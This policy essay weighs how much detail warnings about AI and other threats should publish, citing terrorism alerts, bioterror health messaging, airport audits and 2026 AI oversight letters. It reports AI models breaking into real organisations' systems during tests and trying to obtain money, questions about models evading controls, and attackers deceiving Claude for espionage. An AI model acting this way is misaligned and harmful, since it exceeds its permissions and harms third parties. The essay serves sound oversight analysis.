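The US State Department's rule about who must hear of a threat grew out of the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988. Earlier that month an anonymous caller had told a US embassy that someone would bomb a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt to the United States. The government passed the warning on to embassies, and staff in Moscow could read it on a notice board, but the travelling public heard nothing. Investigators later concluded that the call was a hoax that happened to precede a real attack. Relatives of the dead still objected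 that diplomats had had a chance to change their flights when other passengers had not.

Under the "no double standard" rule, if the department tells American officials about a threat, it must give the same or similar information to other American citizens who face that threat. Under the separate "duty to warn", US intelligence agencies warn intended victims, including foreigners.

The rule may lead officials to delay warning their own staff, because they know they would then have to tell everyone. But anyone holding back a warning can also use the rule to test that decision, by asking whether they have already changed their own behaviour because of the warning.

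AI companies are not subject to this rule, but they could adopt something like it. Suppose a company finds that its new model can imitate voices well enough to fool an IT help desk, and tells its own help desk to stop resetting passwords over the phone. Other companies' help desks will soon get the same calls. Under a no double standard rule, the company would have to give them the same advice. It would not have to share recordings of the imitated voices or explain how its testers made them, because a help desk can change its policy without either. The rule would still let the company keep some evidence for a restricted briefing, as long as it didn't restrict the advice.

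Deciding who is exposed is harder for AI warnings than for terrorism alerts. An embassy can roughly identify the Americans in one city, but almost anyone with a phone could receive a fake call. A company would probably have to publish its advice openly, so attackers would read it too. They would learn that voice imitation works on help desks, and that help desks are about to stop falling for it.

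### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Unlike a terrorism alert, which usually concerns a particular plot over a short period, a warning about an AI capability concerns many possible attackers, most of whom may not have a plan yet, and has no natural end date.

This changes what is dangerous to reveal. The Crocus gunmen already knew how they meant to attack, so the main thing they could learn from a public alert was that someone had noticed. A capability warning, however, can give a reader the idea for an attack. Terrorism alerts are therefore a poor guide to how much an author can safely say about method. They are more useful for judging how much the public can do without knowing the method, since the embassy left it out and its advice was still usable.

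The missing end date also makes people less likely to act. Lindell and Perry give the example of a forecast of a 67% chance of a damaging earthquake within the next 30 years. With no deadline, people tend to put off preparing and wait for news, sometimes until the earthquake happens. Most AI capability warnings also lack a deadline. The survey by Wood and colleagues is more relevant here than research on evacuations, because the households they interviewed were preparing for disasters in general, not for one expected on a known date.

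Their strongest predictor is seeing that others have prepared, and that information is also fairly safe to publish. A warning could report that 40 hospitals have already changed how they verify callers. It should probably leave out the hospitals' names, because attackers could use them to work out which hospitals haven't.

Authors can also give a deadline even though they can't predict an attack. They may know when a model will become public, for example, and can ask people to make a change before then. An expiry date is less useful, because a terrorist plot may collapse or end in arrests, but an AI capability is more likely to spread to other models. It would be better to set a date for reviewing the warning, which may need to cover more systems by then.

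Advice has to be different as well. People can avoid crowds for a weekend, but they can't stay on high alert for years. A capability warning should therefore favour changes that people can make once and then mostly forget about. For instance, a government agency might send this to the accounts offices of small firms:

> Criminals can now use AI to write emails that closely imitate your suppliers and ask you to pay into a new bank account. We do not know how many firms they will target. A more capable model becomes available on 1 June. Before then, make it a rule to ring the supplier on a number you already have before changing any bank details. Do this even if the email mentions real orders. We will review this advice in December.

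This covers the hazard, the people at risk, a deadline and the remedy, and the agency's name at the top would supply the source. It leaves out the prompts, the name of the model and any sample emails, which an accounts clerk wouldn't need in order to follow it.

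## Warning about biological attack: what public health agencies say and leave out

Public health agencies also have to warn people about weapons without helping anyone make them. When they warn about a disease that terrorists might spread, they usually describe the symptoms, how people catch it, how to avoid it and how doctors treat it. They leave out how someone would produce or release the pathogen. This works because victims rarely need that information. Someone with plague needs antibiotics quickly, no matter who released the bacteria or how they grew them.

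Official guidance on these warnings is mostly about honesty and usefulness. *Biological Risks to Public Health*, a conference report, says the World Health Organization (WHO) communicates during outbreaks so that people can decide how to reduce their own risk. Its five principles are trust, early announcement, transparency, listening and planning. According to *How Do the First Days Count?*, a case study of Qatar's response to the MERS virus in 2012, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)'s Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication framework calls on officials to admit what they don't know and say what they are doing to find out. Neither the WHO's principles nor the CDC's framework requires officials to describe a weapon.

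A message can leave out all hazardous information and still be unhelpful. WHO's first messages about Ebola in Liberia in 2014 were that it kills, has no cure, and spreads through eating bush meat. Someone who believed there was no cure would have had little reason to take a sick relative to a clinic.

### What people wanted to know about plague

In 2002 CDC began paying four American universities to find out what people would want to know during a terrorist attack and to write messages in advance. The Pre-Event Message Development Project covered plague, botulism, the nerve agent VX and a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material. CDC's *Communicating in the First Hours* reports 79 focus groups, with almost 900 people, and 129 individual interviews. Researchers recruited people from several ethnic groups in cities and rural areas, including people learning English, and held separate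 groups for health workers and emergency crews.

Wray, Jupka and colleagues (2004), in *Year 1 Summary Report on Results of Focus Groups Conducted about Plague*, describe 14 focus groups with members of the public. Moderators described an imaginary attack in stages, asked participants what they would want to know, and then showed them existing leaflets. Participants wanted to know how plague spreads, how to tell it from flu, what to do if they had been near it, and whether there would be enough antibiotics.

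The leaflets answered some of these questions, but only for natural outbreaks, in which fleas often carry the disease. One participant joked about having killed the dog, then asked, "where does it say what should you actually do?" A rural group seriously worried that people would shoot their pets. Wray and colleagues concluded that people needed separate materials about terrorist attacks.

A leaflet about a bacterial attack would have to tell people if the bacteria might be in the air. This reveals a little about how terrorists might release them, so agencies can't avoid the subject completely. But they can warn people about what they might breathe in without explaining how someone would get it into the air.

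Some participants also asked about what agencies leave out. One wanted to know whether plague was hard to produce or spread, and someone in another group complained that the leaflet didn't say whether terrorists had ever tried to use it. An agency can usually say safely whether terrorists have tried to use a disease. It is harder to say safely how difficult the disease is to produce or spread, because "it's easy" is the kind of statement that caught Zawahiri's attention. If the agency answers only when the truth is reassuring, readers will notice which diseases it won't discuss.

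Members of the public wanted full disclosure, but the health workers and emergency crews hesitated because they feared it would cause panic. Lindell and Perry found that people in disasters rarely panic, so that fear is a weak reason to withhold advice or information about symptoms.

The researchers then wrote new messages. Wray, Jupka and colleagues (2004), in *Year 2 Summary Report on Results of Focus Groups and CRT Interviews*, explain the order they chose:

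1. **Survival:** what to look for, what to do, and how to get help.
2. **Meaning:** why to do it, including how the disease spreads and how doctors treat it.
3. **Assurance:** what the authorities are doing to stop the attack, help the sick and find the culprits.

Researchers tested radio clips, a television clip and a fact sheet about plague on 94 people in ten groups, and interviewed another 30 about the fact sheet. Most groups understood the radio clips reasonably well, but some remembered the symptoms and missed the advice to get medical care urgently. Participants' main complaint about the television clip was the acting. The clip made most groups more anxious, though most participants still felt able to follow its advice.

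The participants were volunteers reacting to an imaginary attack. The researchers also tried to exclude anyone with a history of trauma or mental illness, so the results may understate how frightened people would be. But people seem to ask similar questions when the danger is real. *Fear and Stigma* reports that most SARS calls to a CDC hotline during the 2003 outbreak were about transmission, symptoms and treatment.

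### "Minimal risk" at the Brentwood sorting centre

CDC started the project because of its experience with the anthrax letters. In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least four letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Twenty-two people caught the disease and five of them died.

One anthrax letter, addressed to Senator Tom Daschle, went through the Brentwood mail centre in Washington. CDC believed that sealed envelopes did not release spores, and assured Brentwood's workers that their risk was minimal. On 15 October a member of Daschle's staff opened the letter. Officials evacuated the area and eventually gave 625 people who worked in or near Congress a full course of antibiotics. Brentwood stayed open until 21 October, two days after one of its workers went into hospital with anthrax, and two of its workers died.

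GAO's *U.S. Postal Service* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, found that what health officials thought they knew was much less certain than they realised, and that they had communicated no uncertainty. CDC and the Postal Service both said they would have acted differently if they had understood the risk earlier.

The officials were not hiding the danger from attackers, because they didn't know about it. What they could have published was the assumption behind their reassurance. For example, they might have told the workers:

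> We think your risk is low because we believe sealed letters do not leak. We have not tested this in your sorting machines. We are testing it now, and until we know the result you can have antibiotics if you want them.

An attacker would have learned very little from this, and people who knew how roughly the machines handled letters would have had a chance to object.

The workers lost trust in the health agencies, but only partly because of the false reassurance. *In Their Own Words* (Blanchard, Haywood and colleagues, 2005) reports on focus groups with 36 Brentwood workers, almost all of them African American, and seven Senate employees. Trust had fallen in both groups. The Brentwood workers thought officials had treated them unfairly because of their race and class, while the Senate employees complained of inconsistent and disorganised messages. GAO also found that many postal workers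 had distrusted their managers for years. A better-worded warning would not have fixed that distrust or explained why people in Congress seemed to get better treatment.

Officials also changed their advice without explaining it well. CDC first preferred the antibiotic Cipro, then switched to doxycycline, which worked equally well, cost less and had fewer side effects. News reports had already called Cipro the best drug, so the switch confused many people, including health professionals. CDC later offered some people more antibiotics and an anthrax vaccine. According to the Center for Health Security's *2001 Anthrax Letters* (2016), the vast majority refused the vaccine, and some suspected that the government was using them to test it. Others refused because they had finished 60 days of antibiotics and saw little remaining risk.

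The Postal Service also delayed telling workers at one site how many spores it had found, partly because it didn't know what the numbers meant for their safety. This is a common reason to withhold a number, and usually a bad one. The Postal Service could have released the numbers and said it didn't know how to interpret them. The delay gave distrustful workers another reason to think the agency was hiding something.

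### Smallpox and a risk that was "low but not zero"

The US smallpox vaccination programme shows what can happen when a warning demands much of people without explaining enough. *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), by the Institute of Medicine, a body that advised the government on health, describes it as a decision to vaccinate against a disease that no longer existed. The government announced the programme on 13 December 2002 in case terrorists released the virus. It planned to offer the vaccine first to 500,000 people, then to as many as 10 million, and then to members of the public who insisted. By the end of 2004, fewer than 40,000 people had received it, less than 8% of the first target.

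The target of 500,000 vaccinations was a rough guess. The government's vaccine advisers first recommended vaccinating up to 20,000 people, then raised the figure to 500,000 by assuming about 100 people at each of roughly 5,100 hospitals. Their chair called this a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation. The programme fell short of the target but reached almost twice as many people as the advisers first recommended, so it is unclear how much the shortfall weakened the country's defences.

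In *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*, a chapter of the same report, the Institute of Medicine concludes that the government never fully explained its reasons to the people expected to run the programme or volunteer for it. It didn't tell them why smallpox was the priority, why vaccination had to come before an attack, or where the numbers came from. The president said he had no information that an attack was imminent, yet CDC initially asked states to carry out the vaccinations within 30 days.

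Some hospital leaders suspected that the government knew more than it was telling them. One university health system decided not to vaccinate its staff against smallpox unless a case appeared anywhere in the world, the government provided information about a serious risk, or someone found the virus outside the two places approved to store it. This was a sensible response to a vague warning, and the government could have helped by publishing a similar list of events that would change its advice.

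Officials had told the advisers that the risk of an attack was "low but not zero". That isn't precise enough to decide whether to vaccinate. Suppose a vaccine kills one nurse in a million, but in an attack it would save one nurse in a hundred. Vaccination saves lives on average if the chance of an attack is above 1 in 10,000. Chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are both "low but not zero", yet the nurses should accept the vaccine in the first case and refuse it in the second.

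The government may not have been able to give even a rough figure, and some of its evidence may have been classified. The Institute of Medicine also concluded that someone, presumably at the top of the executive branch, had severely constrained what CDC could say. The word "presumably" suggests the institute was inferring this, and CIDRAP's *IOM says poor communication hurt CDC smallpox efforts* reports that CDC's director, Julie Gerberding, rejected the charge. Either way, officials could have explained why they chose the figure of 500,000 people without giving an attacker anything useful.

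Health workers had other good reasons not to volunteer. CBS News reported that the smallpox vaccine contained a live virus that could make both recipients and their close contacts ill, a concern for people who worked with patients. At first there was no adequate plan to compensate anyone the vaccine harmed. *More questions raised about smallpox vaccinations* (2003) reports that two major unions said they could not recommend that their members volunteer until the government resolved major issues.

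Vaccinations fell steeply in April and May 2003, after reports of heart problems among recipients, some of them fatal, and the end of major combat in Iraq. But the programme had been slow from the start, so neither event can explain the whole shortfall. The known risks of the vaccine, the lack of compensation and the missing explanation could each explain all of it.

The Institute of Medicine relied mostly on surveys, interviews, testimony and news reports, which can't show how much each cause contributed. The missing explanation probably mattered a lot, because people had to weigh a known risk against a benefit that nobody had described. But a fuller explanation might not have produced more volunteers. Later investigations found that the evidence of smallpox weapons in Iraq was weak, and health workers who knew that might have been even less willing to volunteer, though their decision would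 have been better informed.

### Which parts of a health warning work for AI

The same division of detail works well for some AI warnings and badly for others:

| | Plague attack | Phone call in a faked voice | AI that helps people make biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | Fever and cough | An urgent request for money | Perhaps none until people fall ill |
| Route | Infected air | A phone call | Depends on the weapon |
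| Protection | Avoid people who are ill | Hang up and ring the person back | Little that the public can do in advance |
| Treatment | Antibiotics, quickly | Ring the bank | Depends on the weapon |
| Leave out | How to produce or release it | How to fake the voice | Which steps the AI helps with, and how |

A warning about faked voices can follow the plague messages closely. It should start with what to do, since some people who heard the radio clips remembered the symptoms and missed the advice.

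The signs of AI misuse are also less reliable than the symptoms of a disease. Plague causes much the same symptoms after an agency publishes them, but a fraudster who reads that faked voices have odd pauses can remove the pauses. People may then trust a call because it sounds natural. A warning should therefore mainly recommend a check that works however good the imitation is, such as ringing back on a known number.

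A developer may learn that its model could help someone make a biological weapon without knowing which disease that person would choose, so it can't tell the public which symptoms to look for or which treatment to seek. Telling people to stay alert would repeat the mistake of the colour-coded terrorism alerts. It would be more honest to say that most people don't need to do anything yet, and to explain what the developer and the authorities are doing. More detailed warnings can go to people who can act on them, such as companies that sell DNA.

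Developers also publish reassurances, such as a claim that a model gives beginners no meaningful help with a dangerous task. Brentwood is another reason for them to say how hard their testers tried to get that help from the model.

The detail a warning needs about likelihood depends on what people are being asked to do. Ringing a relative back to check that a call was real takes a minute, so most people will do it without knowing how common faked calls are. A legislature asked to delay a valuable product is more like a nurse asked to take a risky vaccine, and will need to know more than that the risk is "low but not zero".

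## Finding out how much detail legislators and regulators need

How much detail officials need depends on what they are deciding. A committee chair can hold a hearing because something looks worrying, and loses little if the worry proves unfounded. A regulator who fines a company has to show what that company did. The table lists roughly the least detail officials need for each of six decisions that might follow a warning about AI.

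| Decision | Least information that would justify it | What the official can usually do without |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a hearing | A credible report of serious harm or a near miss, and who can answer for it | Any method |
| Fund defences | The rough size of the problem, how sure the author is, a remedy, its cost, and when people need it | How the attack works |
| Require testing | Signs that models may have the capability, a test that works, and a reason to think some companies won't run it | The test questions |
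| Set a threshold | Something officials can measure, and evidence that risk rises with it | Results for each model |
| Restrict a release | Results for that model, how much it adds to what people can already use, and why a milder safeguard won't do | A procedure anyone could repeat |
| Penalise a firm | What the firm did, when, and which duty it broke | Hazardous details unrelated to the breach |

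An estimate is detailed enough for legislators and regulators if no answer within its range would change their decision. Suppose a government could spend £10 million on a system that would halve the losses from faked phone calls. This is worth doing if the losses would otherwise be more than £20 million. An estimate of £50 million to £200 million is therefore enough to decide, while a much more precise estimate of £15 million to £25 million is not, because the losses could be above or below £20 million.

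Officials can also use a crude number as a threshold if they let people challenge it. The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that the developer of a model above the threshold can still argue that it does not pose the risks the law is meant to address.

Restricting one company's product takes more explanation. In June 2026, the Trump administration imposed sweeping restrictions on Anthropic's latest models. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that House members from both parties demanded to know why, and whether rival companies should expect the same. A statistic about AI models in general could not have answered those questions.

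### 67 failures in 70 tests

Undercover auditors from the US Department of Homeland Security tried to carry fake explosives and banned weapons through airport checkpoints. The results were secret, but on 1 June 2015 ABC News reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*).

Officials reacted the same day. According to Associated Press' *Homeland Security chief calls for revised airport screening after report* (2015), Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints. He also told the agency to revise its procedures, retrain its officers and retest its equipment. Defense Daily's *Classified IG Report Critical of TSA Prompts Johnson to Examine Screeners* reports that two senior senators asked for briefings.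 They also warned that terrorist groups would "take notice" of 67 failures in 70 attempts, and their warning publicized that number further.

Eight days after the leak, the Senate Homeland Security Committee cited the 95% failure rate at a hearing on the TSA. The hearing also dealt with lost security badges and drug smuggling, so the leak was not the only reason to hold it. ABC had also revealed where one tester hid a fake device, but the senators did not repeat that detail.

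The 95% figure was precise enough. If the 70 tests were a random sample, the true failure rate was probably between 88% and 99%, and either would worry any sensible official. It was less clear what the figure covered. Johnson said the tests had centred largely on one "specific manner" of getting things past screeners. If so, 95% was not the failure rate for every kind of smuggling.

It also mattered who the testers were. After an embarrassment in 2013, the TSA's then head had called its testers "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. Roth (2015), the department's inspector general, told senators in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* that this time his office had used auditors with no special knowledge or training. He also said they had tested the whole checkpoint under realistic conditions at eight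 airports, with consistent results.

These facts give officials a lot of information about the danger without helping a smuggler much. An AI warning could do the same by specifying whether the people who got dangerous help from a model were experts or beginners.

Much of the work to fix airport security had started before ABC reported the leaked number. Roth says Johnson demanded a plan within 24 hours of receiving the preliminary results. Neffenger (2015), testifying as the TSA's new head, dates its first action plan to late May and the start of retraining to 29 May, both before the ABC report. The people doing this work had the secret findings, and the training covered the specific failures. The leak probably added public pressure and interest from Congress, and the acting head may have lost his job because of it.

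The senators could act without knowing the method that the people repairing the checkpoints needed. By the end of September, more than 98% of the TSA's workforce had completed the training. The agency had brought back hand-held metal detectors, increased random checks for explosives, and stopped sending some unvetted passengers through the faster lanes. Neffenger blamed much of the problem on managers who had rewarded short queues, and he asked Congress not to go ahead with planned staff cuts. The 2017 budget request he presented for the agency included money for needs the tests had exposed.

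Neffenger told senators most of this in public. They learned the causes, the remedies and the progress, but not how to get past a checkpoint undetected. Neffenger (2016) later told them that some of the changes had contributed to slower screening.

Vaguer findings seem to have had less effect. In September 2014, Roth's office published a three-paragraph summary of tests on checked baggage. The summary attributed "vulnerabilities" to human error and faulty technology. Roth complained that his office had spent years reporting problems like these without the TSA acknowledging that it needed to fix them. The failure rate may have made the 2015 results harder to ignore, although Johnson was taking them seriously before the public knew about them.

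### What House members asked Anthropic

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had operated on the false premise that they had no internet access. Anthropic blamed the connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company involved in the tests.

On 10 August, 22 House members sent Anthropic's chief executive 17 numbered questions. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), is a useful record of what legislators say they want to know. In the table, "extent" means how far the problem goes, and "confidence" means how good the evidence is.

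| | What the members asked | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | When each incident began, when Anthropic found and stopped it, when it told the victims, and what data the models reached | Timing |
| 2 | Whether Anthropic uses the same models internally, and for what | Extent |
| 3 | When it could have stopped the incidents, and how | Timing, safeguards |
| 4 | Whether anyone had warned it of the risk, and what it did | Responsibility |
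| 5 | Whether it checked Irregular's test environment | Responsibility |
| 6 | Why Irregular missed the incidents, and how it monitored the tests | Responsibility, safeguards |
| 7 | How Anthropic will prevent a repeat, and whether it will pursue self-improving AI before it has those safeguards | Safeguards |
| 8 | Whether it was monitoring the models, and whether they evaded its controls | Safeguards |
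| 9 | What the models were trying to do, with their prompts, scoring incentives and recorded reasoning | Method |
| 10 | How often internal models had exceeded their permissions in the past year, whom Anthropic told, and which systems a model could use to influence its successors | Extent |
| 11 | Whether the models had normal safety training, and what tools and access they had | Safeguards, method |
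| 12 | How many unknown software flaws they found, and whether anyone had reported and fixed them | Extent, safeguards |
| 13 | Whether there were other such incidents, and how Anthropic would know | Extent |
| 14 | Its rules for reporting incidents, and whether it followed them | Responsibility |
| 15 | How a model tried to get real money, and how close it came | Method |
| 16 | What evidence, beyond the models' own reasoning, showed that they thought the internet was simulated | Confidence |
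| 17 | What Anthropic still does not know | Confidence |

Only three questions are wholly or partly about method. Even in question 9, the members said they would accept a detailed description of the models' reasoning instead of the raw record. Question 12 is a good example of requesting the right amount of detail. In it, the members ask how many flaws the models found and whether they are fixed, but not how to exploit them.

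But counting the questions understates how much the members asked for, because they also wanted Anthropic to release the logs publicly. A log of a break-in can show exactly what the model tried and in what order, and might also expose the victims' systems. Public answers about safeguards can be hazardous too. An answer to the last part of question 10, for example, would show attackers which of Anthropic's systems are most worth breaking into.

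Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. The gaps he lists include how often internal models had exceeded their limits, whether anyone had warned the company, and its rules for reporting incidents. If he describes the reply fairly, fear of helping attackers is a poor reason for most of these gaps, but a better one for withholding the prompts and details of the attempts to get money, which he also lists.

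Casar also asked which models, dates and kinds of test were included in the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic had reviewed. These details matter because they could change the incident rate. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but if, for example, only 300 of those runs had a working internet connection, the rate would be one in 100 among the runs in which a break-in was possible. A legislator deciding how worried to be needs the rate among those runs, and publishing it would not help anyone repeat the attack.

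More detail would not necessarily have produced a hearing, because the members who wanted one already had enough information to justify it but lacked the power to call it. In a separate letter, also from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, members asked the Speaker of the House to schedule hearings, citing what Anthropic and OpenAI had already announced about their models hacking other organisations. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* points out that the power to schedule them lay with the Speaker, Mike Johnson.

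### What the European Commission asked developers

The European Commission does have the power to demand answers. It sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act in late August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describe the subjects:

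| What the Commission asked about | Main concern |
|---|---|
| How developers stop people or AI from stealing a model | Safeguards |
| How much access they give outside evaluators | Safeguards, confidence |
| What they do with safety advice from outsiders | Responsibility |
| How they monitor use after release | Safeguards |
| How they comply with copyright rules | Responsibility |
| A summary of the data they used for training | Responsibility |

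None of these is about how to misuse a model. But a full answer to the first would be very useful to a thief, so the Commission would have to guard it carefully.

The AI Office's requests for information went to more than 30 companies. dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reports that these included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of the models that the law treats as riskiest received extra questions.

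The European Commission's *Article 91* also requires the Commission to state the purpose of a request, specify the information it needs and set a deadline. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the European Commission's *Article 92* lets it ask for source code. A company with inadequate safeguards can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Before imposing such a fine, officials need evidence about that company and its models, which a general public warning can't give them.

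General advice needs much less detail. In July 2026 the EU proposed a plan on AI and cybersecurity. A document published by the Council of the EU cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete has been doubling over months rather than years, but does not describe the tasks. According to the European Commission (2026), the plan includes a secure platform for testing AI and encourages organisations to fix software flaws faster. Bertuzzi (2026) notes in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that the plan consists mostly of recommendations. A rough trend is enough to support such recommendations, since fixing flaws faster is a good idea even if the trend turns out to be slower.

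### Asking officials what would change their minds

Letters and testimony are weak evidence of what officials need, because they show what officials asked for in public but not which answers changed a decision. Members of Congress also write letters partly for voters to read, and they have no reason to limit what they ask for.

To find out how much detail legislators need, researchers could give their staff different versions of the same warning, some describing only the size of the problem and the remedy, and others also describing the method. They could then compare what the staff recommended and how sure they were. Interviews would also help, especially if they covered real decisions, because people asked what they would like to know tend to ask for more detail.

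Someone writing a warning can ask the official's staff what they are deciding, when they will decide, and what information would change the decision. Suppose a health committee asks a developer for the prompts that got a model to help with a biological weapon. If the committee is deciding how many emergency beds to fund, the prompts won't help, and it should ask how many patients to plan for. If it is deciding whether the developer lied about its safeguards, someone independent has to see the prompts, but that person doesn't have to be on the committee.

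### Depending on the company that gives the warning

The main objection to giving officials only conclusions is that officials then have to trust whoever wrote them. Anthropic told Casar that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the break-ins. He replied that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate that claim while the company withheld the logs.

Officials have reason to doubt frightening claims as well as reassuring ones. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told dpa that industry warnings about AI wiping out humanity could be marketing. A company can benefit from making its product sound powerful, and officials can't easily dispute a claim like "our model succeeded in 80% of tests" without seeing the tests. The airport failure rate was easier to believe because it came from auditors who didn't run the checkpoints.

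People usually reply that officials can have someone else check. Roth gave the Senate subcommittee that oversees the TSA's budget his full secret report, so its members did not have to rely on his public summary. The Commission can send in its own experts. Anthropic has agreed to an independent review of its incidents by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

This works only if the checkers have enough skill and access. Forty of the 140 staff members at the European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen says models have become so advanced that evaluating them is increasingly difficult and takes expertise and time. Bertuzzi adds that Brussels has been relying on negotiated access to American models.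 Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access may be reluctant to annoy it.

Officials shouldn't have to take a company's word for a serious claim, but that is a weak reason to publish the method, since most legislators couldn't interpret a hacking log and some attackers could. The company should instead say in its warning who outside the company has examined the evidence and what they were allowed to see. If nobody has, officials can still hold a hearing, but they should insist on an independent check before accepting the company's claim that a model is safe to release.

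## Giving potential victims the detail they need to protect themselves

Some potential victims can't act on a warning without knowing the method of attack, though legislators usually can. A hospital checking whether hackers are already in its network has to know what traces to look for. A company that makes DNA to order has to know which dangerous orders its screening software misses. More detail makes people safer when defenders can tell that the warning applies to them, can act on it quickly, and gain more from the detail than attackers do.

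How quickly potential victims can act matters because attackers read a public warning at the same time as they do. Suppose 1,000 clinics use booking software with a flaw that an AI model has found. If nobody publishes the flaw, criminals will discover it anyway and break into 50 clinics over the next year. If a health agency publishes it, they will break into every clinic that doesn't switch off the faulty feature within three days. Publishing is better only if more than 95% of the clinics act in time, leaving fewer than 50 exposed. That might be possible if switching the feature off takes five minutes, but not if it means replacing the whole system. If the agency has contact details for all 1,000 clinics, it should write to them privately first. The message will probably leak, but the clinics will have a head start.

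The condition gives different answers for different groups:

| Who | Can they tell it applies to them? | Can they act quickly? | Detail worth giving them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software operators | Yes, if they know the product and version | Often, if there is an update or a feature to switch off | Product, version, what to do, traces of a break-in |
| DNA synthesis firms | Yes, and there are few enough to contact directly | Yes, once someone has updated their screening software | What the screening misses, in private |
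| Fraud targets | Sometimes | Yes, if the check is simple | The fraudster's story, and the names of fake apps or firms |
| General public | Rarely | Only simple steps | The harm and the advice |

DNA firms need some of the most hazardous detail in the table, but they are the easiest group to tell privately. Publishing what their screening misses would help malicious customers at least as much as the firms, and it wouldn't help a firm that doesn't screen.

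Software operators often know that a warning is for them but can't act on it in time. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that is very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by 22 May the company had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws and knew of patches for 75. Publishing full details that day could have given attackers as many as 455 unpatched flaws to try. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so they had time to design patches.

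Anthropic therefore published totals and a few examples, and advised everyone to install updates sooner, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep thorough logs. Most of this advice helps no matter which flaw an attacker uses, so operators can follow it without knowing the flaws.

Some defenders would struggle even with perfect information. A water company with no security staff, for example, may need an engineer more than a list of flaws. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and that defenders of critical infrastructure and open-source software were severely short of resources. It offered free scans to open-source projects and on-site engineers to infrastructure defenders.

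### The milk paper

Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled a terrorist attack on the US milk supply with botulinum toxin, a danger that mainly one industry could fix. In 2005 the Department of Health and Human Services asked the National Academy of Sciences not to publish their paper in its journal, and one official called the paper a road map for terrorists.

The journal delayed publication while the academy met officials, then published the paper anyway. Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, argued in an editorial that terrorists could already find the important information easily, and that the analysis would help people plan defences. The dairy industry said it had already tightened security after the September 2001 attacks and changed how it heat-treated milk, which would destroy more of the toxin. Wein thought voluntary measures were too weak and wanted the government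 to make its security guidelines compulsory.

Dairies could tell that the paper was about them, and they could lock their tanks. But the government could have given them the analysis privately. The better reasons for publishing were that other scientists could check the model and that the public could put pressure on dairies that had done little. For public pressure, at least, it would have been enough to publish the likely consequences and the remedy.

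Alberts's point about availability is also weaker than it looks, because a paper that collects scattered facts and works out their consequences saves an attacker effort even if every fact was already public. No such attack has followed, but that is poor evidence that publication was safe, because attacks of this kind are very rare anyway.

### Indicators of compromise

Some details, such as indicators of compromise, help victims a lot and attackers very little. These indicators are traces that defenders can use to find an attack, such as an internet address the attackers used, a website they registered, or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A hospital can search its records for the address and should investigate any match, even if it had no idea it was a target.

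Publishing an indicator, such as a server's address, alerts the attackers that they have been spotted, and they may move to a new address. But the old address stays in their victims' records, so it can still reveal past break-ins. Other criminals learn almost nothing from it about how to carry out an attack. Indicators sometimes point to the wrong people, for instance when the attackers used an innocent company's hacked server.

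AI may make some indicators of an attack, such as a malware file's fingerprint, go out of date faster. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it got through. Changing a file changes its fingerprint, so defenders also need to know how such an attacker behaves, for example that it may suddenly copy an entire mailbox.

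People targeted by fraud can use indicators too. In the same report, Anthropic names ten dating apps from a network designed to defraud users. Anyone can check those names against the apps on their phone in a few seconds. The fraudsters can rename the apps, but someone who has been chatting on one for a month will still recognise the old name.

### A report without any indicators

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a handful of them. It estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the hands-on work. The report covered each phase of the attack and explained in general terms how the group had deceived Claude, but it left out indicators of compromise, which drew more criticism than the same omission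 in any other AI warning.

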